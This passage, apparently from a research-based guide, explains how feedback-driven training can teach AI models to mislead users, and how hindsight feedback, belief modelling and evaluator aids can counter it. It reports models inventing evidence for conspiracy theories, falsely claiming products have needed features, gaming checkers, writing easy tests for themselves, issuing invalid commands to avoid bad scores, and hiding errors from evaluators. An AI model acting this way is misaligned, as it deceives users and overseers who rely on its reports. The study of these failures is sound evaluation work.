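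The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 increased belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly didn't follow the instruction to promote the theories, and it reduced belief in them by 14 points.

It is less clear which AI people would reward. In the first two experiments, participants thought that the AI promoting conspiracy theories had better arguments, gave them more new information and was less adversarial. A pooled analysis of all four experiments suggests the opposite, so a developer can't be sure whether ratings will favor the truthful version.

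### True statements that mislead

The AI in the third experiment raised belief in theories that were mostly false, even when its claims were accurate. It could do this by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for example by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A fact-checker checking such a conversation line by line may find nothing to correct.

Flattery can work in the same way. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models an assistant that supplies examples fitting the user's guess instead of examples drawn from the world at large. Suppose a user is trying to find a hidden rule for sequences of three numbers. The user suspects "even numbers rising by two", but the true rule is "any rising numbers". The assistant offers 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules.

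The user thinks the two rules are equally likely and assumes that the assistant picks valid sequences at random. If one rising sequence in ten happens to fit the narrower rule, each such example is ten times as likely under the user's guess as under the true rule. After two examples, the odds are

10 × 10 = 100 to 1

and the user is 99% sure of the wrong answer. Their reasoning was sound, and every example was valid. Their mistake was to assume that the examples were random, when the assistant had chosen them to fit. (The numbers are invented.) In an experiment based on this model, ordinary GPT behaved much like an assistant told to confirm people's guesses. Participants who saw random examples came across sequences that contradicted their expectations, which the sycophantic assistant never showed them.

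### Measures that tell informing from misleading

The accuracy of the AI's claims is the easiest of these measures to automate. A tester should record both the number of claims and the share that are false. In the most persuasive conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, models made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, or almost seven per conversation. In the average condition, models made 5.6 claims and 16% were inaccurate, or about one per conversation.

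Because true claims can mislead, the tester also needs to measure the accuracy of the resulting belief. For a claim that is known to be true or false, the simplest measure is how far the person's belief is from the truth:

change in error = |belief afterwards − truth| − |belief before − truth|

Truth is scored here as 100 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If someone starts out 55% sure of a false conspiracy theory, ending up 43% sure reduces their error by 12 points, while ending up 69% sure increases it by 14. For opinions, the tester can ask about the underlying facts. If an AI has persuaded someone to support rent control, they should be better than before at answering questions about what happened to rents and construction in cities that tried it.

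Studies need to measure users' confidence separately from their accuracy, because a sycophantic assistant can make users more overconfident without changing their answers. If 100 users each answer a question and are 90% sure on average, but only 60 are right, they are overconfident by 30 percentage points.

How long a change in belief lasts shows how much it matters but not whether it is good, because a false belief that lasts is worse than one that fades. Durability is most useful when measured alongside accuracy, for example by repeating the same factual questions a month later to see whether true and false beliefs fade at different rates. By then, people may also have checked what they heard or acted on it.

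Finally, the tester can tell people how the AI changed their mind and ask whether they stand by the change. Costello and colleagues did something close to this. They told misled participants what the AI had done and used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory then fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the AI misled them. In the fourth experiment, follow-up corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations but preserved the effect of the debunking ones, as a tester would hope.

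Since people received the disclosure and the rebuttal together, these results can't show whether learning about the method alone would have been enough. A tester could separate the two by first disclosing only the method, for instance that the system had picked each reply from 12 because a model predicted it would change the person's opinion most. The tester could then ask for the person's belief again, provide the missing facts, and ask once more. Cheng and colleagues told their participants at the end that the AI's stance had been assigned in advance, and could easily have asked them again then who was right.

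People's answers after a disclosure can be wrong. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warning people of political bias in ChatGPT made it less persuasive, even though it was arguing for the expert consensus and had been told not to deceive. Someone can reject a true belief because they resent how they were persuaded of it, or keep a false one because they still find the arguments convincing. Their answer is the best evidence of whether they accept how they were influenced, but the tester has to check the belief itself against the facts.

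## Collecting feedback after the result is known

Someone who gives a thumbs-up straight after a conversation is partly making a prediction. The assistant has told them that the flight is booked or that the laptop will suit them, and they rate it on the assumption that this is true. With *hindsight feedback*, the developer asks for the rating later, when the person has seen what happened. This is the most direct change a developer can make to the training signal, because the evaluator has much less to predict.

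### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make the case for hindsight feedback using advice, which helps people mainly through what they do afterwards. Let U be the total value to the user of whatever follows from their decision. Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, but there are two ways to estimate it:

foresight value = average of U, using what the user believes after the conversation

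hindsight value = average of U, using what a separate source says about the world

The assistant's words can change the first average without changing the product. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. A suitable set is worth 1 to them and an unsuitable one −1. The cheapest set's listing doesn't give its resolution, and only 30% of such sets have 8K. The assistant says that this one does, and the customer becomes 95% sure of it. (The numbers are invented.)

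foresight value = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

hindsight value = 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × (−1) = −0.40

A more confident claim would raise the foresight value further but would not change the hindsight value. The conversation still affects hindsight feedback by influencing which television the customer buys, as advice is supposed to do.

Liang and colleagues also calculate how much an evaluator misses by giving feedback after N periods instead of waiting forever. Each period counts for γ times as much as the one before. If the value of a period can vary by at most 1, the comparison between two assistants is off by at most

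γ<sup>N+1</sup> / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, that is about 3.1 out of a possible total of 10 after 10 periods, and less than 0.05 after 50. This assumes that the evaluator sees everything that has happened by then, which is often untrue.

### Simulating the consequences

Waiting is slow, and it would be hard to justify letting people buy the wrong products so that a chatbot can learn from it. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences:

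1. A user, real or simulated, talks to the assistant.
2. The user decides what to do, such as buying one of three televisions or none of them.
3. A *world model*, here a language model that predicts consequences, works out what follows, for instance whether the television has the feature the user needs.
4. An evaluator compares two such interactions, knowing how each turned out, and picks the better one.
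5. Training makes the assistant more likely to produce the kind of conversation that evaluators pick.

The world model must not rely on what the assistant said. If its prompt included the conversation, the assistant's claim that a television has 8K might cause the world model to simulate a television with 8K. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt. The world model may still be wrong about televisions, but the assistant can't make it more wrong by praising one. For this reason, even a copy of the assistant's own language model can serve as the world model.

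Independence doesn't make the simulator accurate, though. If it overrates a brand, the assistant can get higher ratings by steering people towards that brand. The evaluator still reads the conversation too, so a charming assistant may get a better rating for the same result.

With *partial hindsight*, the evaluator learns about the product the user bought. With full hindsight, which Liang and colleagues call *oracle hindsight*, the evaluator also learns about the products the user turned down.

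### The shopping experiment

The main experiment took place in a simulated online shop with 10 kinds of product. Each customer had a requirement and a choice of three options. Every option had a price and eight features, some of which were unspecified in the shop's data. The assistant could see this data, but the customer had to ask about features and sometimes about prices.

Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, played the customers, the evaluator and the world model. The assistants were much smaller models, Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues trained them on 10,000 comparisons and tested them on 1,200 new cases, scoring each customer's result by a simple rule:

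- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid

In one case, two televisions had 8K resolution, priced at $1,860 and $1,438. The data didn't list the resolution of a third, priced at $1,010. Buying the $1,438 set scores 1, and buying the $1,860 set scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. The assistant trained on immediate feedback said the $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with partial hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

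The table shows the results for Llama 2. In PPO training, the assistant keeps writing new replies for a reward model to score, while direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a fixed set of comparisons.

| Training method and feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Utility (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
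| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but pushed average utility down to −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable and would have done better to buy nothing. Hindsight training raised both satisfaction and utility, but a utility of 0.18 is still only a little better than buying nothing. Llama 3 showed the same pattern when it recommended restaurants and online courses.

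### Testing the assistants on people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned half to each of two versions of Llama 3. Each person shopped for one product, which had to meet a requirement set by the researchers. They could ask about the feature they needed and about prices, and saw replies their version had written in advance. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep the product.

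| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. Higher first ratings went with higher utility among people who used the hindsight-trained version, but there was no significant link among those who used the other version. Honest answers seem to make even immediate ratings more informative, presumably because customers can base them on accurate information.

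The participants spent no money of their own and found out for certain, within about five minutes, whether they had chosen well, while real buyers may need months to find out. The feedback used in training came from a language model. When Liang and colleagues checked that model against people in 10 scenarios, it agreed with the majority every time, but a model that agreed only 90% of the time would still have about a one-in-three chance of agreeing in all 10.

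Both kinds of training also affected Llama 3's scores on tests unrelated to shopping. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether models recognize made-up claims, it scored 57% originally, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after hindsight training. On hallucination tests from another benchmark, TrustLLM, the averages were 44%, 43% and 50%, in the same order. Most of the gap between the two trained versions on HaluEval comes from immediate feedback lowering the score, while most of the gap on TrustLLM comes from hindsight training raising it. The hindsight-trained model also did better than the one trained on immediate feedback on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

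### Waiting for real consequences

A company with a live product can sometimes collect real hindsight feedback. Coding tools are well suited to this because programmers tend to delete code that doesn't work. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimized its coding assistant, Copilot, for how often programmers accepted its suggestions. This risked favoring many short, simple suggestions, so GitHub also began to optimize for how many of the accepted characters stayed in the code. Its newer model does 20% better on that measure.

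The makers of Cursor also track whether their model's edits stay in the code. In an A/B test, Jackson and colleagues found that training on live feedback made edits 2.28% more likely to stay and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Users currently respond within an hour of an edit, but as coding agents take on longer tasks, the team expects to get feedback less often and on finished work instead of single edits.

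Programmers keep bugs they haven't noticed, so the code they keep isn't necessarily good. Feedback at the end of a task counts as hindsight only if the user can see how the task turned out. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows what can happen when they can't. Kongsilp had small language models serve simulated customers and retrained them each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In some runs, a program checked the true result, and in others, a separate model judged success from the customer's reaction.

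Customers in a simulated shop knew whether they had the right product. Models trained on true results rose from 13 to about 62 points out of 100 within a week. Training on customers' reactions could also work, but one version of the judge that interpreted them mistook polite remarks such as "thank you so much for trying" for success. Three of the five models trained on its judgments almost stopped buying anything. A stricter judge, which waited for a clear verdict, kept four of five models close to the top score for two weeks. Their scores then fell, for reasons Kongsilp couldn't establish.

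Kongsilp next used τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark from the GAUGE audit, where customers can't see the company's database. The stricter judge interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it chose for training, the agent had failed and the customer had sincerely thanked it. On airline tasks, the success rate of the larger models trained on these conversations fell from 25% to 2%, while the rate of those trained on true results rose from 28% to 35%.

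Using true results caused a different problem. The models succeeded mostly on airline tasks, so they learned mostly from those, and the larger models' success rate across all tasks fell from 23% to 13%. These figures are rough because each group had only three models, but a developer should check that successes on easy tasks don't dominate training.

Missing results can distort training as well. Cursor's team used to discard any example in which Composer issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes a gap that is harder to fill. An assistant can see a user reject unwanted help, but if it stays silent, it never learns whether the user needed help.

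Some results arrive too late to be useful for training. In advertising, a person may buy something weeks after seeing the advert, so a system trained too early treats future buyers as people who weren't interested. *DMRL* (2026) reviews ways to correct for this, including predicting long-term results from early behaviour. Training then relies on a forecast again, so developers need to keep comparing the forecast with the results that eventually arrive.

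Even when the result is clear, it may not be clear which decision caused it. This is the *credit assignment* problem. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, had AI models do the buying for a simulated food wholesaler for 90 days. If a model left restaurants short of food, they reduced their orders weeks later. Nine models completed 323 runs, and in only 21.4% of them did the model write that falling orders were linked to its own shortfalls. In 3.7% of runs, the model made the link and promptly protected all of its customers from further shortfalls. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the falling orders to outside demand on day 33 and didn't act until day 71.

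That experiment tested AI agents, but people have the same difficulty. A shop owner who finds in March that profits have fallen can't easily tell which piece of advice from January caused the drop. A developer can make this easier by storing each recommendation along with what the assistant and the user knew at the time.

### Automatically checked rewards

In some tasks, nobody needs to give a rating. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks each answer and returns the reward. For example, a program could reward the travel assistant only when the airline's database shows a seat. Wen and colleagues also used this method when they compared rewarding correct answers with training on approval. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits RLVR with driving recent progress in reasoning models.

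However, the program checks only what its developers thought of. A rule that looks for any seat in the user's name would reward a booking for the wrong day. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns that a checker can reward code that doesn't do its job if it runs only tests the model can see or accepts printed output as proof. It proposes testing the checker on tricky inputs before training, a technique called *fuzzing*.

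*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measured the damage a faulty checker can do by training a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately flawed checkers while an exact checker recorded the true reward. In every repeat of the experiment, one flaw led to a lower true reward than training on the exact checker did. The model exploited another flaw even more. A developer can copy this design by keeping a second, stricter check out of training and watching whether the gap between its scores and the training checker's scores grows.

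Many kinds of advice can't be checked by a program. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research agents, describes a "reliability cliff" where a reward's agreement with the truth falls sharply once it can't be checked mechanically. When an AI recommends a television, a program can confirm the price and resolution, but the customer has to say whether they like it.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object more generally to rewarding results, and explicitly mention hindsight feedback. A system trained on results may find a multi-step plan that produces good-looking results in a way its overseers don't understand and wouldn't have approved. In one of their experiments, a model wrote tests and then code that had to pass them. When the reward for passing also counted towards the test-writing step, the model learned to write easy tests.

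Farquhar and colleagues would instead reward each step according to whether an overseer thinks in advance that it is a good idea. This relies on the foresight that Liang and colleagues want to remove. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that their method can't prevent sycophancy, because a single flattering reply can earn the reward. For shopping advice, hindsight addresses the more pressing problem. The objection to hindsight matters more for agents that work unsupervised for days and can influence how others measure their results.

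### Good luck and wounded pride

People who know the result of a decision tend to judge the decision by it, even when the result was a matter of luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told students about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. On a scale from −3 to 3, students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died, although the odds were the same.

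That experiment had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of it with 692 people, each of whom saw one result. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure, a large effect. Even people who said results shouldn't count gave higher ratings after a success.

Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is evidence of a bad decision when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, particularly if the decision-maker has a reason to deceive them. An assistant that can see product data hidden from the customer fits this description well.

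Luck also tends to average out in training. Suppose one assistant's advice works 92% of the time and another's works 85% of the time, and an evaluator compares one result from each. The better assistant succeeds where the other fails in 0.92 × 0.15 = 13.8% of comparisons, and the reverse happens in 0.08 × 0.85 = 6.8%. The better assistant therefore wins about two-thirds of the comparisons that aren't ties, so thousands of comparisons would favor it even though a single one is weak evidence. A simulator can help further by showing the evaluator many possible results of the same decision.

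People may also defend their own choices. *Escalation of commitment* means putting more into a failing plan, often because one chose it. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for a 1976 study of how personal responsibility affects this. If the same applies to ratings, a customer who chose an expensive laptop might call it a good buy to avoid admitting a mistake. In the study by Liang and colleagues, people readily lowered their ratings after bad purchases, but they had no money at stake. A developer could also ask someone who didn't make the purchase to judge the result.

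### Defects that people never discover

Hindsight doesn't help if the person never learns that the assistant told them something false. In another shopping case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. The purchase met the requirement, so the customer, with only partial hindsight, had no reason to complain. Full hindsight would have revealed the cheaper model.

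A hidden defect can defeat hindsight feedback even when people are honest and nobody has bad luck. In this invented case, a home camera has a flaw that lets strangers watch its video. An assistant that conceals the flaw gets a rating of 5 out of 5. An assistant that mentions it sells a safer but more expensive camera and gets a 4. Each year, 10% of the owners who don't yet know about the flaw discover it, and they change their rating to 1. After one year, the average rating for concealment is

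0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

| When customers give the rating | Owners who know about the flaw | Average for concealing it | Average for mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| After one year | 10% | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| After two years | 19% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| After three years | 27% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| After an inspection of every camera | 100% | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Waiting a year to collect feedback reduces the reward for concealing the flaw but doesn't remove it. Honesty scores higher than concealment only when more than 25% of owners know about the flaw, which takes three years, and strangers can watch all the owners during that time.

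Comparisons make this worse because they record which interaction the evaluator preferred but not by how much. After a year, nine comparisons out of ten favor concealment, however angry the tenth owner is. Most comparisons favor honesty only once more than half of the owners know what was concealed, which takes seven years.

Inspections work much faster. If the company tested slightly more than one camera in six during the first year and told the owners what it found, more than 25% of owners would know by the end of that year, and honesty would get the higher average rating. If the feedback came from comparisons instead of ratings, the company would have to test about 45% of the cameras. A simulator could reveal the flaw to every evaluator immediately, but only if it has information about the flaw that didn't come from the assistant.

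## Correcting for what evaluators cannot see

Some results arrive too late to train on, and most evaluators never learn about others, such as the flaw in the home camera. In these cases, a developer can estimate what evaluators believed when they gave feedback and use that estimate to infer from the feedback what they value, or give them better evidence before they judge.

### Working backwards from beliefs

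In the software installation example, a clean log looks worth 0.76 to users and a reported failure looks worth 0. Suppose the developer has also asked users what they make of a clean log, and found that they are 80% sure the installation worked. If a success is worth *a* and a hidden failure is worth *b*, then

0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 0.76

The original values, 1 for a success and −0.2 for a hidden failure, fit this equation. Values of 0.7 for a success and 1 for a hidden failure also fit, but they would make hiding errors the best policy. The averages below assume, as before, that half of all installations succeed.

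| | Success 1, hidden failure −0.2 | Success 0.7, hidden failure 1 |
|---|---|---|
| How much a clean log looks worth | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Average value if the assistant reports errors | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Average value if the assistant hides errors | 0.40 | 0.85 |

More feedback on clean logs and reported failures can't show which set of values is correct, because both predict exactly the same feedback. The second set is absurd, since nobody would rather have a hidden failure than working software, but a training algorithm can't rule it out unless the developer builds in that knowledge.

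One new kind of comparison is enough. The developer runs the installed software in front of users, so that they are certain it works, and asks them to compare this verified success with a reported failure. With β = 1 in the usual formula for people's choices, they will pick the success about 73% of the time if it is worth 1, and about 67% of the time if it is worth 0.7. Once several hundred picks have established that *a* = 1, the equation gives

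*b* = (0.76 − 0.8) / 0.2 = −0.2

and hiding errors is no longer the best policy.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the developer knows exactly how evaluators form beliefs and has unlimited comparisons. A candidate G̃ for the true return then fits all the feedback if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where G is the true return. The constant c doesn't affect training. G′ is a change in values that makes no difference to how anything looks: for every observation, it averages zero under the evaluator's beliefs. In the example, G′ takes 0.3 from a success and adds 1.2 to a hidden failure, and 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0. G′ must also be something the developer could produce by giving each state of the environment a reward and adding these up over time.

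Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the *ambiguity*. In their NumPy example, the requirement that rewards add up in this way leaves no ambiguity, so feedback determines the true return up to a constant. In the CUDA example, ambiguity remains because a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. Feedback therefore determines only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward model could fit the feedback perfectly while giving an enormous reward to successes with error messages off. The assistant would then learn to hide errors even though the developer had modelled the user's beliefs correctly.

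Lang and colleagues tested the method in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour. Accounting for the simulated user's beliefs produced the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also constructed a case in which values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does, so a developer should check for ambiguity before relying on the correction.

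### Getting the belief slightly wrong

A real developer will know users' beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, as long as there is no ambiguity and the errors in the beliefs are small enough to begin with. Their bound has the form

error in inferred values ≤ ρ × (size of G) × Q

where ρ limits the error in the beliefs. Q is a factor that can become very large when the feedback only barely determines some of the values.

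The installation example, with the verified success included, shows why Q matters. A hidden failure is really worth −0.2 in every row.

| Users' actual belief in success | Developer's assumption | Inferred value of a hidden failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79% | −0.14 |
| 80% | 75% | 0.04 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.40 |

In the second row, an error of five percentage points is enough to make hiding failures look slightly better than reporting them. The mistake leaves users only 0.10 worse off per installation, because the two policies were close in value. In the last row, an error of one point does more damage. Users who are 99% sure of success hardly consider that a failure might be hidden, so their feedback carries almost no information about how bad one would be. The correction is therefore least reliable with the most trusting users, who are also the easiest to mislead.

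### Modelling what evaluators notice

Lang and Forré model an evaluator's beliefs about features, such as security flaws, which is more practical than modeling beliefs about whole sequences of events. Their model has four parts: the features the evaluator cares about, how strongly each is actually present, how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and anything known in advance about which values are plausible.

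In one of their examples, a person rates code. Suppose valid code is worth 1 to this person and a security flaw is worth −3 (the numbers are invented). If they miss the flaw in a valid program, they rate the program 1. If they never notice a flaw, their ratings contain no information about how much they mind flaws, and a reward model that gives flaws a positive value fits the ratings just as well as one that gives them a negative value.

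In another program, the evaluators do notice the flaw, and they rate it −2. The 3-point difference between the two ratings is the penalty for the flaw, so the developer can correct the first program's score from 1 to −2 even though the evaluators didn't notice its flaw. This works only if evaluators catch each kind of flaw at least sometimes and the developer knows which flaws they caught.

Lang and Forré prove that a belief model can differ from the evaluator's actual way of thinking and still be good enough if it meets two conditions. It must *cover* the real model, meaning it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the real model could produce, and it must leave no ambiguity of its own. A looser model covers more possibilities but can leave more ambiguity. In one example, an evaluator watches a hand press a button on a small grid and doesn't care about the scene's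 orientation. A model that tracks orientation still works if it has to give mirror images the same reward. Without that restriction, some ambiguity remains.

They suggest building such a model from a capable AI model, using its internal activity as the features. A second version of the AI would stand in for the evaluator. This version could be prompted to think like the evaluator, or it could be an earlier, less capable one with similar blind spots. The developer would use the second version to fit rewards to the evaluator's feedback, then use the first to apply those rewards to full records of events.

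Lang and Forré tested none of this, and they consider the stand-in for the evaluator the most speculative part. A model told to think like a typical evaluator may give typical answers while its internal activity still reflects what it knows. Their proofs also assume that the stand-in covers the real model exactly, and they give no guarantee for one that nearly does. An easier place to start is a task where information is missing from the log and a more capable AI could infer no more from it than a person could. For such a task, the developer can use a single model and show it only what the evaluator saw while it learns the rewards.

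### Beliefs about what the system can do

Evaluators also have beliefs about the system's abilities. A traveller who trusts an assistant to rebook missed flights might approve a tight connection that a more doubtful traveller would reject, even if both care equally about arriving on time. A reward model that does not account for this difference in trust will treat it as a difference in what they want.

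Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such beliefs change people's preferences. They recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car and told them their answers would help improve it. Some first saw the car drive well, some saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. In both clips of each pair, the car drove legally along the same route, but in one it drove more cautiously and in the other it drove faster, which would be dangerous if it made a mistake.

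People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious than the other about 31 percentage points more often than less cautious. The control group didn't differ significantly from either group.

After attention checks and balancing, the analysis covered only 46 people per group, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Watching a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. But people's written comments on the car's skills were more negative after the crash video, which supports the idea that their beliefs about its abilities had changed.

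Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge by what the system will realistically be able to do after training. In a simulation, they trained an agent to reach a goal near a cliff while some fraction of its moves were random. Feedback from a simulated rater who knew the true fraction produced the best results at three of the four levels of randomness. When half the moves were random, the average score was −7.36 with this rater and −8.45 with one who assumed the agent had perfect control. The exception was when 10% of moves were random, where the average score was 1.47 with the accurate rater and 3.11 with the one who assumed perfect control.

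One recommendation is to tell raters about a system's known limits, or to show them its latest behaviour between rounds of feedback. A developer who does this should record what each rater saw, because a change in the briefing could itself change the ratings.

### Giving evaluators more evidence

Showing evaluators what happened is often simpler than modeling what they believe. If the person rating the travel assistant can see the booking tool's error next to the assistant's claim of success, the developer has no false belief to correct for. Access to tool calls also made the AI judge in the GAUGE audit much more informative. But logs can run to thousands of lines, and people may need help finding the relevant part.

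In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested different kinds of help with deciding whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that reached the most common verdict.

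The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and individual people working without it judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how accurate individuals were on the 280 difficult sentences.

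| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right, but misled them when it was wrong. Only search results combined with selected quotations helped people when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. This combination was also the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Search results alone made no significant difference, and neither did a debate format with one case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate".

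Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when several people voted on each difficult sentence with quotations to help them. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individuals without help were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped these more experienced raters on the difficult sentences, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. A company that tests an assistant on new raters should therefore test it again after they have practiced.

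Sending only doubtful cases to people also misses the mistakes an AI makes with high confidence. By these figures, the fact-checker made about 236 mistakes, roughly 125 of them in sentences where its confidence was high. A developer who pays for expert checks should use some of them on randomly chosen cases where the AI's confidence is high. Lang and colleagues similarly suggest combining a few expensive judgments, made with full information, with many cheap ones.

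Help can also leave people less accurate than the AI they are checking. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could discuss each question with GPT-3.5, an old model that had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, and they knew it was usually but not always right.

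People were right about 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's original answers. On average, they moved towards the model's answers even when those answers were wrong, though by less than when they were right.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better on the questions the model had got wrong, but not significantly better overall. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's long answers online, and one group also received research guidance from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones, and the guidance did not help overall.

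Critiques written by another model have a similarly mixed record. Lang and Forré cite an experiment in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Jain and colleagues cite another in which an AI critic outperformed individual people, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. A tester should therefore compare assisted evaluators with unassisted ones and with the assistant's own verdicts, and report separately the cases where the assistant was wrong.

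### When nobody can check the answer

All of these methods need someone who can find out the truth at least occasionally. In the extreme case, the AI knows a fact that no evaluator can check. The developer could then learn it by asking the AI, but would need a reason to trust the answer. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*, where latent knowledge is what an AI has worked out but doesn't necessarily report.

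Suppose a developer trains a *reporter*, a part of the AI that answers questions about what happened, and rewards it when its answers match those of human evaluators. It could learn to report the truth or to predict what the evaluators would believe. The table shows how each kind of reporter would answer the question "Did the installation work?"

| What happened | Evaluator's answer | Truthful reporter | Reporter that predicts the evaluator |
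|---|---|---|---|
| Success, working software shown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failure, error in the log | No | No | No |
| Failure, clean log | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training questions resemble the first two rows, both reporters get every answer right, so their scores are the same. If the training also includes questions like the third row, where the evaluator's answer is wrong, the truthful reporter scores lower. With three such questions out of 100, it scores 97 and the other reporter scores 100.

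The developer could ask an expert to correct those three answers. A reporter that had learned to predict the original evaluator would now lose points, but one that had learned to predict the expert would score 100, the same as the truthful reporter. It would still be wrong wherever the expert is fooled. Better experts are fooled less often, but the questions they answer correctly still can't distinguish a reporter that predicts them from a truthful one.

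This is the same ambiguity problem, except that the missing information is about what the reporter has learned rather than what the user values. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described it as unsolved and pointed out that anyone questioning an AI this way also has to translate between the AI's concepts and a person's.

One line of research examines an AI's internal activity instead of its answers. Lang and Forré cite work in which this activity sometimes revealed whether a statement was true even when the model's output was false, which could lead to a lie detector for AI. But if researchers train the detector on statements that people have labelled, it might also learn what people believe instead of what is true. A fairer test would use questions that experts once answered confidently and wrongly, with the corrected answers kept out of the training data, because the experts' beliefs on those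 questions differed from the truth.

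## Designing a study that separates the two effects

Suppose a team replaces its travel assistant, and the average rating rises from 4.0 to 5.6 out of 7. The new version has a stronger model, which gets more bookings right. It also describes its work more warmly and confidently. Comparing the two versions can't show which change raised the ratings, because each user got either both changes or neither.

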